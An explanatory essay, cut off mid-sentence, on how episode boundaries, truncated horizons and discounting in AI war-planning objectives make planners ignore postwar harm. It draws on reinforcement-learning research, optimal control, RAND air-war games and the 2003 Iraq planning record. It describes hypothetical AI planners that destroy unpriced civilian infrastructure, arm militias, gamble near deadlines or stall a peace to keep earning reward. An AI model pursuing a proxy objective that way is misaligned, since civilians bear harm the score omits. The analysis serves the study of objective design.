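# Episode boundaries and truncated horizons in AI planning objectives for war

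## How a campaign is written down as an episode

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses actions to maximise a stated objective. Some planners search through possible sequences of moves, some solve an optimisation problem, some learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and some are language models working from a written prompt. Each needs a score that covers a certain stretch of time, called an episode. Only events during the episode can raise or lower the score, so even a large event after it ends has no effect.

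A chess program can safely stop scoring when the game ends, because nothing follows checkmate. After a war, the people who live where it was fought still have the broken bridges, the unguarded arms depots and whatever government remains. If a planner is scored only until the fighting stops, two plans that win equally fast with the same losses get the same score, even if only one of them leaves a working country behind. Nobody has to intend this, because it follows from where the designer ended the episode. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, can cause much the same neglect even when the episode has no end.

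### The terms, with an air campaign as the example

Suppose a planner has to run an air campaign for thirty days. Each morning it receives a *state*, a description of the situation that includes how many aircraft it has, how many air-defence batteries and brigades the enemy has, and which bridges and power stations still work. It then picks an *action*, here the day's list of targets. By evening the situation has changed, and the planner receives a *reward*, a single number calculated as, say, one point for every battery destroyed minus five for every aircraft lost. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the thirty-day episode, and the planner's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

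One day's reward is a poor guide to the quality of that day's action. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward may result from a series of earlier actions. Strikes on radar sites on day 3 may bring little reward that day but save several aircraft on day 10. Planners therefore often work with a *value function*, which gives the return a policy can expect from each state onwards. A morning with few enemy batteries left and a full squadron on the runway has a high value, even if the previous day brought no reward.

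An episode can end in two ways. It may reach a *terminal state*, where something in the situation itself ends it, such as checkmate in chess or "combat has ceased" in the campaign. Or it may end by *truncation*, where something outside the situation cuts it off while the situation continues, as when the computer resets the simulation after its thirty days. The distinction changes what a learning algorithm records. After an ordinary step, many algorithms add the reward just received to an estimate of the next state's value, a procedure known as bootstrapping. At a terminal state they leave out the estimate, because no further rewards will follow. Pardo and colleagues say it is a common mistake to treat a time limit the same way. The algorithm then records zero for everything after day 30, although day 31 would have brought rewards and losses of its own.

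### Two ways of adding up the rewards

R(1) is the reward for the first day, R(2) is the reward for the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each day of delay. Counted from the start of the campaign, the two returns that Pardo and colleagues distinguish are:

| | Fixed period of T days | Unlimited period |
|---|---|---|
| Return | R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹R(T) | R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) + … with no last term |
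| Discount factor | may equal 1, since the sum has a last term | below 1, to keep the sum finite |
| Leaves out | everything after day T | any real deadline, and anything that earns no reward |

The gap between the two columns has an exact size. Cut the unlimited sum after day T, and the remainder is the value of whatever state the campaign has reached by then, shrunk by T days of discounting:

unlimited return = fixed return + γᵀ × V(state on day T)

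where V is the value function and both sides are averages over what might happen. So the fixed-period return omits one thing, the worth of the situation that the campaign leaves behind. If that worth came out the same under every plan, the omission would not matter, because it would move all the scores by the same amount and leave their order alone. The trouble comes from plans that score alike up to day T and leave very different situations.

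A toy problem from Pardo and colleagues shows how much a time limit can change the best policy. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts exactly T steps, the best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step, because the episode ends before any penalty. If the trap stays the same but the time limit is removed and γ is set to 0.99, the jump is worth 1 − 99 = −98 at the moment of jumping, so the best policy is never to jump.

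An unlimited return can still leave out what happens after a ceasefire. Designers also use it for tasks that end, following a convention that Pardo and colleagues also describe. They treat the end as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. If "combat has ceased" is such a state, the formula continues forever but adds only zeros after the ceasefire.

### How a war objective acquires an end

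The simplest way to end an episode is after a fixed duration. An analyst might pick thirty days because the munitions will last that long, or because longer simulations take too much computing time. Suppose that on day 29 the planner can strike a power station that supplies both the enemy's radars and a city's water pumps. The episode includes the radars losing power but leaves out most of the days the city goes without water. If the thirty-day limit is only a convenience, this is truncation, and the designer can in principle correct it by adding an estimate of the final state's value. If the limit is real, say because a legal mandate expires, the state should include the number of days remaining, since the same balance of forces has a different value with twenty days left than with one.

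A designer can instead end the episode when a condition is met, such as the enemy force being destroyed or a ceasefire being signed. The episode then has no fixed end date, and the planner's own actions affect when it ends. "Ceasefire signed" ends the episode before anyone can tell whether the ceasefire holds, while "ceasefire in force for a year" would include some of the aftermath. Handling time limits correctly doesn't help here, because the designer has made the condition a genuine terminal state, and the algorithm counts nothing that happens after it.

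An objective can also end without any stopping rule. Suppose the simulation runs for ten years, but every item on the reward list concerns combat: batteries destroyed, aircraft lost, ground taken. Once the fighting is over, those items stay at zero and the remaining nine years or so contribute nothing, whatever happens to the water pumps, which were never on the list. A longer episode does not fix this, and neither does an estimate of the last state's value, because the correct estimate for such a list is zero. This ending is also the easiest to miss in a review, since no line of the program sets it. One objective may well combine all of these endings, and removing the time limit would then look like a repair but change very little.

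### The military end state and the day after

Military staffs also write down where an operation ends. The US armed forces plan from Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists as the keystone document for joint planning. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, planning at the operational level turns national guidance into activities aimed at strategic and operational objectives and at "attaining the military end state". The military end state is the set of conditions under which the armed forces have met their own objectives, and it closely resembles the terminal state of an episode. Termination criteria are the standards that must be met before a government can call an operation finished. Micciche (2026), a US Army strategist, counts setting them among the tasks that suffer when policymakers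 concentrate on battles. Joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgement takes precedence over it, whereas an optimiser has no judgement to set against its objective.

According to Micciche, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, set something like an episode boundary on his own planning when he told policymakers, "You pay attention to the day after, I'll pay attention to the day of."

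The remark is a little unfair to its author. *After Saddam* (2008), a study by RAND, a policy institute that works for the US Army among others, reconstructs the planning, relying in good part on Franks's own memoir. In December 2001 Franks presented President Bush with a four-phase campaign. His forces had to reach the end-state objectives of each phase before the next could begin. Phase III would end with the regime's forces beaten and its leaders dead, captured or powerless. Phase IV, after the hostilities, would take "years, not months", and he later spoke of needing as many as 250,000 troops. The plan did include the aftermath, but the slides on phases were back-ups, and he showed them only because Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, asked a question.

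It is disputed how much weight the aftermath carried in the planning. In *A Modern Major General*, a review of the memoir, Bacevich objects that the plan provided for nothing close to 250,000 troops, and that the matrix of targets and methods from which Franks began ignores the aftermath. The RAND researchers take the same matrix as a sign that Franks had the Iraqi population in mind from the start. The commanders' decisions about their forces seem better evidence than either reading. In February 2003, after war-gaming their own plan, some of the land forces' staff planners concluded that the campaign would produce conditions "at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". Their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, kept the combat plan because the Iraqi army was the most immediate threat, there were too few troops for both combat and the aftermath, and he preferred to take the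 risk early in Phase IV rather than during the fighting. Then, as US forces entered Baghdad, Franks and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of a further division, although the plan called for the force to keep growing until it had met the end-state objectives.

*ON POINT II*, the U.S. Army's own history of the campaign, concludes that the major commands and the Pentagon emphasized the first three phases. The Third Infantry Division's after-action report, cited in a Hoover Institution essay, says that higher headquarters gave the division no plan for Phase IV. This seems to contradict the RAND account, in which staffs at every level planned for Phase IV, but the dates partly reconcile the two. The land command released the final draft of its detailed postwar plan on 12 April 2003, three days after Saddam Hussein's statue fell in Baghdad.

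Iraq is an inexact parallel to a machine's objective, but the differences are useful. The commanders gave the aftermath a low weight, whereas an episode boundary gives it a weight of zero. They also had staff who could see the problem and raise it, even if nobody pressed the point after February. The commanders did not decide when the war was over, either. Franks told reporters during the invasion that the president would determine that, in remarks published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. With an AI planner, whoever writes the objective decides before the campaign starts what counts as its end.

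The RAND researchers recommend instead that planners begin with the political circumstances that would mark the real end of the war and work backwards from there to the fighting. In the notation above, that means deciding what V(state on day T) should be before choosing any action. Several of the safeguards that researchers have proposed for AI planners attempt a version of this. Others try instead to limit damage or keep a human in charge of each step. A method that works in a simulator may still fail in a war, and four questions help to judge whether it will.

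1. Does it need a model of the postwar period? Bootstrapping past a time limit works only if the estimates are reliable, as Pardo and colleagues say themselves. US planners in 2003 did have a picture of postwar Iraq, in which the police stayed at their posts and the ministries kept running, and it was wrong.
2. Does it need many repeated trials? Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots on one short episode after another, a few hundred steps at a time. A particular war happens once. Simulated wars can repeat as often as anyone likes, but their aftermath contains only what the programmers put into it.
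3. Does it hold against an opponent who adapts? The simulated robots had no enemy. An enemy who works out where a planner's limits lie, or which event closes its account, can arrange to profit from them.
4. Who sets its numbers, and who can correct them? How many aircraft a stable government is worth is a political judgement, and somebody has to enter a figure for it. Correction is no simpler. When Franks and Rumsfeld halted the reinforcements for Iraq they changed a plan that their subordinate commanders had agreed to, and by the RAND account nobody asked the planning staffs.

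## Costs that fall after the end of scoring

A planner can find the best policy for a thirty-day campaign by backward induction, which starts with the last day and works back to the first. The value of each morning is the highest total the planner can get from that day's reward plus the value of the next morning. The calculation therefore needs a starting value for the situation after day 30. For a terminal state, this value is always zero, as Sutton and Barto note in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning.

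### Working back from zero

The state has two parts, M and W. M is the military situation (aircraft, enemy batteries and brigades), and W is the number of working water pumps in a city. We assume for now that the pumps have no effect on the fighting and that the reward depends only on M and the action chosen. V₃₀ is the value once thirty days have passed, V₂₉ is the value with one day left, and so on.

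1. After day 30, V₃₀(M, W) = 0, whatever M and W are.
2. On the morning of day 30, V₂₉(M, W) = the highest available R(M, action) + γ × 0. W appears nowhere on the right-hand side.
3. On the morning of day 29, V₂₈(M, W) = the highest available value of R(M, action) + γ × the average of V₂₉ over the situations that might follow. R does not contain W, and by step 2 neither does V₂₉.

The same step applies to each earlier day, back to day 1. The *shadow price* of a pump is how much the best achievable score would change if the city had one more pump, or V(M, W + 1) − V(M, W). These two values are equal on every day of the campaign, so the shadow price is zero on day 1 as well as on day 30. This result holds for any discount factor γ. The same argument applies if a ceasefire ends the episode, whatever the date.

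Things that do harm only after scoring ends also count as zero. *Explosive weapons with wide area effects*, a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes streets and backyards littered with unexploded ordnance that goes on killing long after hostilities end. Each shell that fails to explode should lower a plan's score, but under this objective the planner can leave ten thousand of them behind without penalty.

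Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system continuously over time, has a matching condition on the shadow price of a stock, usually written λ(t) at time t. Texas A&M University's *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2023), lecture notes on an article by the economist Robert Dorfman, derives λ(t) as the rate at which the best achievable total rises with the stock. If the designer adds a terminal value φ for the stock left at time T, λ(T) equals the rate at which φ rises with that stock. Wang (2026), in *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables*, states that λ(T) = 0 if there is no terminal payoff and the final level of the stock is free. If the designer requires a given number of pumps to be working at time T, the final level is no longer free, so the condition doesn't apply and a pump can have a positive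 shadow price.

The continuous version also covers things that are useful both during the war and after it. Suppose a generator powers a radar, which is worth u points a day to the campaign, and will later power a hospital. In the simplest case that Texas A&M University works through, where the stock stays constant, the stock's shadow price at time s is (T − s) × u. The generator is therefore worth 20u with twenty days left, u with one day left, and nothing at the end. Even on the first day, the price doesn't include the generator's later value to the hospital.

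Wang also describes a way to simplify such problems. If neither the payoff nor the equations for the other variables depend on some variable, the modeller can delete it, solve the smaller problem, and work out the deleted variable afterwards. The pumps meet this condition, so a competent modeller who wanted a faster program could remove the city's water supply from the model, and the orders it produces would stay the same.

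### Why the planner spends what it does not price

A planner whose scoring stops when the war ends is likely to leave the pumps in worse condition than chance alone would, because many of the things a country needs after a war can also yield some advantage during it.

Dorfman's rule for the best choice at any moment is to balance the immediate gain from doing a little more against the value of the stock this uses up, which is the shadow price multiplied by the amount used. When the shadow price is zero, the stock used up has no value in this calculation, so the planner continues until one more unit of the action brings no immediate gain.

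In a hypothetical example, a planner can strike a city's power network up to five times. The strikes add 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 points of combat advantage in turn, and each causes 1.5 points of harm after the war. A planner that gives this harm no weight makes all five strikes, and the last three add 1.6 points of advantage and 4.5 points of later harm. If it counted the harm in full, it would stop after two. Even a weight of one tenth would rule out the fifth strike, because the weighted harm of 0.15 points would exceed the 0.1 points of advantage.

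The damage will therefore be uneven. A museum with no military use also has a shadow price of zero, but the planner has no reason to strike it because that would use up a bomb and gain nothing. The things at risk are those the planner can convert into combat advantage, such as power stations, bridges and fuel stores. It can also gain the loyalty of local militias by giving them weapons that nobody will collect later, or free a battalion to fight by leaving an arms depot unguarded.

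### Two plans compared

The following figures are hypothetical. Plan A wins quickly by destroying the power network and the bridges. Plan B leaves them standing and takes twice as long. The costs could be measured in lives, money or some agreed mixture, as long as the unit is the same for both plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Days of combat | 30 | 60 |
| Total cost of combat | 100 | 240 |
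| Cost per day afterwards | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the 1,000 days afterwards | 2,000 | 500 |
| Full cost | 2,100 | 740 |

A planner scored to the end of combat chooses Plan A, at 100 against 240, and the choice isn't even close. Scored in full, Plan B wins by 740 to 2,100. The extra 140 spent on combat under Plan B saves 1,500 afterwards, which is more than ten to one. (These totals weigh every day equally. Discounting changes them, as a later section works out.)

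If costs are counted from the first day of the war, Plan A has the lower running total through day 113 and Plan B has the lower total from day 114. A four-month episode would therefore have been long enough to pick the better plan here, but nobody could have known that without an estimate of the daily costs after combat.

Scoring only to the end of combat can still rank plans correctly. If Plan A's aftermath cost only 0.6 a day, its full cost would be 700 and it would be the better plan. The ranking reverses only when the plan with the lower combat cost has a higher aftermath cost, and the difference in aftermath costs is larger than the difference in combat costs. Such reversals might be uncommon among plans picked at random, but a planner searches for the lowest combat cost and will use up postwar assets where that lowers it. Its top-ranked plans are therefore likely to include those with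 the highest aftermath costs.

### A theorem about objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when, in general, an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can all go together, and each has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

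Their first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This generalizes the exchange from the power network.

An attribute at its floor might still be tolerable, depending on how low the floor is. The main theorem covers every utility level u, however low. For any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's floor lies below it, complete optimisation leaves the human at u or worse. This holds if and only if, for every u, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.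 If the condition fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that the robot maximises while utility keeps returning to u or above.

The paper illustrates the result with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the proxy includes only the first two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls steeply. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss.

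The theorem does not include an end date, so applying it to an episode boundary requires treating "water supply a year after the ceasefire" as an attribute that the objective omits. That seems a fair description of what the boundary does. Some of the model's other assumptions fit a war better than others.

Troops, munitions and time are limited, so using them for one purpose leaves less for others. A battalion on guard duty, for example, can't fight at the front. Some outcomes avoid this trade-off, as when an early surrender spares both soldiers and infrastructure such as pumps, but a planner will pursue those opportunities first and then face the trade-offs that remain.

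Compactness is plausible too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it follows if each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes. Destroying one more battery adds little once the enemy's army has collapsed, while losing a city's last generator is worse than losing its first. Their proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and draw separately on resources, which is false of a city, where the pumps need electricity. However, these conditions are only sufficient, so the theorem may still hold when they fail.

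A city cannot have fewer than zero pumps, so utility has a floor, and the claim that it can fall without limit should not be taken literally. To show that total utility can fall below a particular u, such as its level before the war began, the floor only has to be low enough to allow it. Famine or a second war could well bring the total below u.

The assumption that the robot optimises completely fits war planning least well. A campaign lasts a limited number of days and faces an enemy who interferes, whereas the model has no enemy. The theorem also requires the proxy to keep rising with each attribute it includes, but a count of enemy batteries destroyed stops rising once the last battery is destroyed. A planner that has limited abilities, or a target it can finish, may stop while utility is still rising. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what happens as planners improve than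 about any one system. The example of the two plans above requires much weaker assumptions, since a single choice between them is enough to produce the loss.

### Whether penalties for damage already cover this

A military lawyer might object that no serious planner's objective would count only combat results. It would also penalize civilian deaths and damage to infrastructure, and those penalties would apply before the episode ended.

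A penalty applied at the time of a strike can account for harm that continues after scoring ends, but only if it covers the full duration of that harm. Suppose a strike on day 10 of a thirty-day campaign disables an electrical substation for 400 days, and each of those days counts as 0.5 points of harm to the city. The total harm is 200 points. If the designer deducts all 200 points at the time of the strike, the end of the episode makes no difference. If the designer counts only the twenty days left in the campaign, the penalty is 10 points, and a strike that saves 12 points' worth of aircraft scores as worthwhile. A reviewer who checked only that the objective penalized damage to substations would approve both versions.

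A scoring cutoff is more likely to leave out deaths than damage, because the objective penalizes a death on the day it happens. If an attack on a substation cuts off a hospital's electricity and a patient dies as a result on day 40, after scoring has ended, the score omits that death. To include it, the designer would have to add expected later deaths to the penalty for damaging the substation.

A penalty can account for harm after scoring ends, but only if somebody has forecast what follows the damage. A fixed penalty per substation is unlikely to be enough, because it treats the loss of the tenth the same as the loss of the first. The ICRC's *Indirect effects of explosive weapons in populated areas* (2024) uses the example of a substation, where damage generally interrupts the electricity supply, which affects water, sanitation and health care. Such effects are interconnected, and they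 tend to accumulate and get worse over time. A city may be able to reroute its power after losing one substation but have no way to do so after losing ten.

Some harmful acts cause no immediate damage that the objective could penalize. When a planner withdraws the guards from an arms depot, nothing is damaged that day. Arming a militia may well raise the score at first. The objective penalizes such acts only if the designer anticipates each one and assigns it a penalty.

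The objective could instead reward good preparations for the peace, but this can encourage the planner to delay it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that confuse reward, which belongs to things wanted for their own sake, with value, which also belongs to things that lead to them. In the paper's main example, a small reward for an intermediate goal is enough to make the best policy stay there forever. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a long spell in an ordinary state, so staying put gives a higher average reward. By analogy, a planner that earned points for every day it guarded a water plant might put off the settlement that would let the guards go home. A single penalty for destroying the plant does not create this problem, because the planner gains nothing by waiting.

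The law of armed conflict covers harm that comes after the fighting. It prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to the ICRC's *War in cities* (2017), attackers must take into account reasonably foreseeable "reverberating" effects and actively gather information to assess them, which in some cases may include finding out how a city's essential services depend on one another. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, similarly argues that an assessment of strikes on oil installations in Tehran cannot stop at immediate casualties. On this reading, a penalty that covers only the days up to the ceasefire falls short of the legal standard as well as the strategic one.

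A designer could use the legal standard to decide which consequences to weight, but not how heavily to weight each one. Lawyers apply the standard to one attack at a time and to harm that was reasonably foreseeable. It mostly doesn't cover whether the next government can pay its police, which may decide whether the war starts again.

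## How the best plan changes as the end approaches

Ending the scoring on day 30 distorts the plan more on some days than on others. Anything that produces its benefit gradually, like the generator in the previous section, loses value as the end approaches. For example, a raid that keeps an enemy squadron out of the air for the rest of the campaign adds less to the score the later it happens. A planner does well to launch such raids while plenty of time remains, but near the end it does better to switch to actions that score points right away. An *end effect* is a change in the best plan that occurs only because the end of scoring is near.

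### The last strikes of an air campaign

Mathematicians at RAND studied air campaigns as games in the 1950s. In *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign*, Dresher (1954) analysed a finite series of missions of two kinds, against the enemy's air force and against surface targets. In *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, Berkovitz and Dresher (1959) had each commander divide aircraft among three tasks at every strike. Counter-air missions destroy enemy forces, air defence weakens the enemy's counter-air missions, and support of ground operations adds to the score.

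Working back from the last strike, as in the previous section, shows that only ground support has value in that strike. Destroying an enemy bomber on its airfield prevents damage only in later strikes, and there are none. Air defence has no value either, because the aircraft it saves have no more missions to fly. Berkovitz and Dresher found the same pattern in *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960), where bombers can fly counter-air or ground support and fighters can fly air defence or ground support. Both sides put everything into ground support in the last strikes. In the early strikes both should randomise, presumably because a predictable division of aircraft would help the opponent.

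The result depends on both sides having the same last strike. If the enemy expects to keep fighting after that strike, its best time to attack the planner's airfields is when the planner has stopped defending them. Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, solved a symmetric air war for both finite and infinite campaigns, but a war in which only one side has a last strike is a different game, and probably a more realistic one.

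### Isaacs's war of attrition and attack

Rufus Isaacs, also at RAND, founded the theory of differential games, in which opponents steer a system continuously over time. His war of attrition and attack is the continuous counterpart of the RAND air games, according to Taylor (1970), in *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki (2024), in *On Isaac’s War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach*, give its equations. Nations U and V have forces x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates

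x₁′ = m₁ − c₁·v·x₂  and  x₂′ = m₂ − c₂·u·x₁

Here m₁ and m₂ are the rates at which the two nations produce weapons. U sends a share u of its force against V's force and the rest to the main battle, while V sends a share v against U's. The constant c₁ measures how effective V's weapons are against U's, and c₂ measures how effective U's are against V's. The score is the integral of (1 − v)x₂ − (1 − u)x₁ over the length of the war, which is V's total contribution to the main battle minus U's. V tries to maximize the score and U tries to minimize it.

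The shadow prices of both forces are zero at the final moment T, so in the last phase both nations send everything to the main battle. Benghebrid and colleagues assume that V has the more effective weapons (c₁ > c₂). Solving their equations backwards from T shows that V stops attacking U's force 1/c₁ days before the end, and U stops attacking V's force √(2/(c₁c₂) − 1/c₁²) days before the end. With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.1 per day, V switches with 5 days left and U with about 8.7. Neither time depends on production rates or force sizes, provided that neither force runs out.

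### A sixty-day campaign

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified, one-sided version of Isaacs's game, in which the enemy makes no decisions, builds no aircraft and never shoots down the planner's aircraft.

The planner has x aircraft and the enemy has y. Each day the planner sends a share u of its aircraft to attack enemy aircraft and the rest to ground support. The attacks reduce y at the rate c·u·x. The score is the integral of (1 − u)x − y over T days, so each aircraft on ground support adds 1 point a day and each surviving enemy aircraft subtracts 1.

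On day t, one aircraft earns 1 point if it flies ground support. If it attacks enemy aircraft instead, it destroys c of them, each of which would have taken away 1 point a day for the remaining T − t days, so it saves c(T − t) points. Attacking enemy aircraft is better while c(T − t) is greater than 1, so the best plan is u = 1 until 1/c days remain and u = 0 afterwards. In optimal control terms, the shadow price of an enemy aircraft is −(T − t), which shrinks to zero as the end approaches.

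Suppose the planner has 100 aircraft, the enemy starts with 600, c is 0.1 and the campaign lasts 60 days. For the first 50 days the planner destroys 10 enemy aircraft a day, which leaves 100. It then has 10 days left, or 1/c, and it switches. The alternative is to carry on attacking enemy aircraft to the end:

| | Switch on day 50 | Never switch |
|---|---|---|
| Points from ground support, days 50 to 60 | 1,000 | 0 |
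| Points lost to enemy aircraft, days 50 to 60 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Score for these ten days | 0 | −500 |
| Enemy aircraft left on day 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Points those aircraft cost per day after day 60 | 100 | 0 |

The switch gains 500 points within the horizon. If the fighting continues and nobody attacks the remaining 100 aircraft, those aircraft cancel the gain within five more days.

Given the same aircraft and the same enemy, a planner with a shorter horizon leaves more enemy aircraft undestroyed. With a 30-day horizon, it stops attacking them on day 20, when 400 remain. With 10 days or fewer, it never attacks them. With 70 days, it destroys the last one on day 60, when it would have stopped attacking them anyway.

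Extending the campaign later does not undo the harm done by planning for a shorter one. Suppose that on day 60 someone changes the planner's end date to day 120. The planner goes back to attacking enemy aircraft and destroys the last of them by day 70. Over the full 120 days, it still scores 1,000 points less than if it had planned for 120 days from the start, because the enemy kept aircraft for longer.

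### Fixed-length battles and fights to the finish

Many battles have no fixed end date. Taylor compares battles of fixed length with fights to the finish, which last until one side has lost a whole force. His main two-sided model extends one by H. K. Weiss. Each side has infantry and supporting weapons such as artillery. The infantry do each other negligible harm, and each side divides its supporting fire between the enemy's infantry and supporting weapons. The score is a weighted count of the survivors on both sides.

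Taylor finds that the best choice of target in a fixed-length battle depends on the attrition rates, the weights given to survivors and the length of the battle, but not on how many infantry or guns either side has. This assumes that no force is wiped out before the end. A commander who is losing badly should therefore follow the same timetable as one who is winning easily. If only the infantry count in the score, the guns always end the battle by firing at infantry, though they may fire at the other side's guns first.

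The reason is the same as in the air campaign. Destroying a gun protects infantry for the rest of the battle, so it is worth less as the end approaches, whereas destroying an infantry unit is worth the same at any time. For two identical sides, Taylor's formula puts the switch from guns to infantry at 1/k hours before the end, where k is the number of enemy guns that one gun destroys in an hour. If k is 0.05, both artilleries fire at infantry for the last twenty hours, so in a fifteen-hour battle they never fire at each other.

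The weights can also reverse the result. If surviving guns count for enough in the score, both sides fire at guns until the last minute. For a simpler one-sided model, Taylor finds weights that remove the switch (discussed in a later section). So in the final phase, the best target is whatever earns the most points per round when the score is counted, which may not be infantry.

The best plan changes when the same contest is fought to the finish. When only the infantry count, each side chooses a target at the start and keeps to it until that target is gone, and the right choice depends on the two sides' initial forces. Taylor explains that the battle now ends when a force reaches zero, so the shadow prices at the end depend on the forces that are left. In plainer terms, a planner can't know how long a destroyed gun would have kept firing without knowing how long the battle will last, and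 that now depends on the size of the forces.

When the score counts several types of survivor, a side may also change targets in a fight to the finish, but Taylor thinks only the loser does so. He proves this for a one-sided model, in which riflemen face a mixed force of, say, riflemen and grenadiers, but only conjectures it for the two-sided contest. In the one-sided model, the side choosing targets finishes off one type before turning to the other if it is winning, but may switch early to the type with more weight in the score if it is losing. In a fixed-length battle, both sides may switch, whoever is winning.

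Taylor calls his combat models "too simple to be taken literally", and they assume perfect information about the enemy's strength. He warns more generally that the analyst's choice between a battle of fixed length and a fight to the finish can change the recommended tactics, even if the forces and weapons stay the same. He considers the estimate of a fixed length critical, because a longer battle may require a different plan from the start. He also suggests that the two sides may need different conditions for ending the fighting. In a guerrilla war, the insurgents might be finished when their numbers fall to a certain level, and the government's side when its people tire of the war.

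### Learning agents that know how much time is left

Isaacs and Taylor calculated their switches from equations. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such equations, but it can learn similar end effects if its state description includes the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without this information.

The simplest case, the Last Moment problem, is the trap described in the first section. An agent that knows the time can learn the best policy. An agent that does not know the time cannot tell one step in the starting state from another, so it cannot save the jump for the end, and the best it can do is never jump.

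In the Queue of Cars problem, an agent drives a car that is stuck in slow traffic, nine places from an exit, and it receives a reward only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place away and an overtaking car stays where it is the other 10% of the time. With one step left, the agent should overtake, because that is more likely to succeed. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake on the last step if it has not moved. This gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit, against 88% if it overtakes at once. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The agent that knew the time learned to adjust its risks to the time and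 distance remaining. Agents that did not know the time settled on worse strategies, which differed from one training run to the next.

In this problem, an agent that collides loses only the chance of a reward. Once too little time remains to reach the exit safely, the agent has little left to lose by making a dangerous move. A planner with a war aim to achieve by a fixed date would be in the same position if its objective counted the aim but not the consequences of a failed gamble.

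An agent may also stop pursuing a goal that it can't reach before the episode ends. In a small grid world, Pardo and colleagues offered a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner, charged 1 point for every move, and ended each episode after three steps. The agent that knew how much time was left went for the nearest goal if it could reach it in time, and otherwise stood still. Standing still makes sense if nothing after the third step matters. In a campaign, a planner that behaved this way would stop work on a prisoner exchange, for example, as soon as it calculated that the exchange couldn't take place before the deadline, even if it could take place a week later.

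One example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that knew the time learned to hop normally for most of the episode, then throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little more distance. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a photo finish. The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The agent that did not know the time did not learn to dive.

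Hiding the clock from the agent in response to these results would have two drawbacks. First, across 19 simulated control tasks, agents that knew the time remaining performed significantly better and trained more stably. Second, hiding the clock may not work. Pardo and colleagues note that other observations can reveal the time, such as the distance a robot has covered. A campaign planner that sees how much ammunition remains, or how far a deployment schedule has run, may be able to infer the approximate date. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, the designer can instead use Pardo and colleagues' correction for time-outs, which a later section covers.

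Researchers have continued to develop agents with finite horizons for reasons unrelated to real deadlines. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) train an agent to predict its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. The agent learns the value for a horizon of h steps from the value for h − 1 steps or fewer, much like the backward induction in the previous section. No estimate depends on itself, so the method avoids a kind of instability that affects other learning algorithms. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that a finite horizon lets a designer avoid the bias towards short-term rewards that comes with discounting. However, the agent then ignores all rewards beyond the horizon, whereas discounting reduces their weight gradually. A later section covers whether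 language models behave similarly when a prompt gives them a deadline.

### How much of a long campaign the end distorts

In the air campaign, the planner's behaviour changed only in the last ten days. This pattern is common. The physics paper *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) describes the best policy for a process of fixed length as having two phases, with the policy depending on the time only in the second, near the end. If the first phase takes up most of a campaign, an analyst might hope to tolerate the second.

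Turnpike theory gives conditions under which this happens. In 1958, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the best path of economic growth to a turnpike, an American toll road. A driver on a short trip may do best on minor roads, but on a long trip "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that adds some distance at each end. In optimal control, the turnpike is usually the steady state with the best running score, where a steady state is a situation the planner can maintain indefinitely. The best plan for a long period goes to this state, stays near it, and may leave it towards the end.

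Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a precise version for linear systems with quadratic costs, where both the starting state and the final state are given. At time t, the combined distance of the state, the action and the shadow price from their steady values is at most

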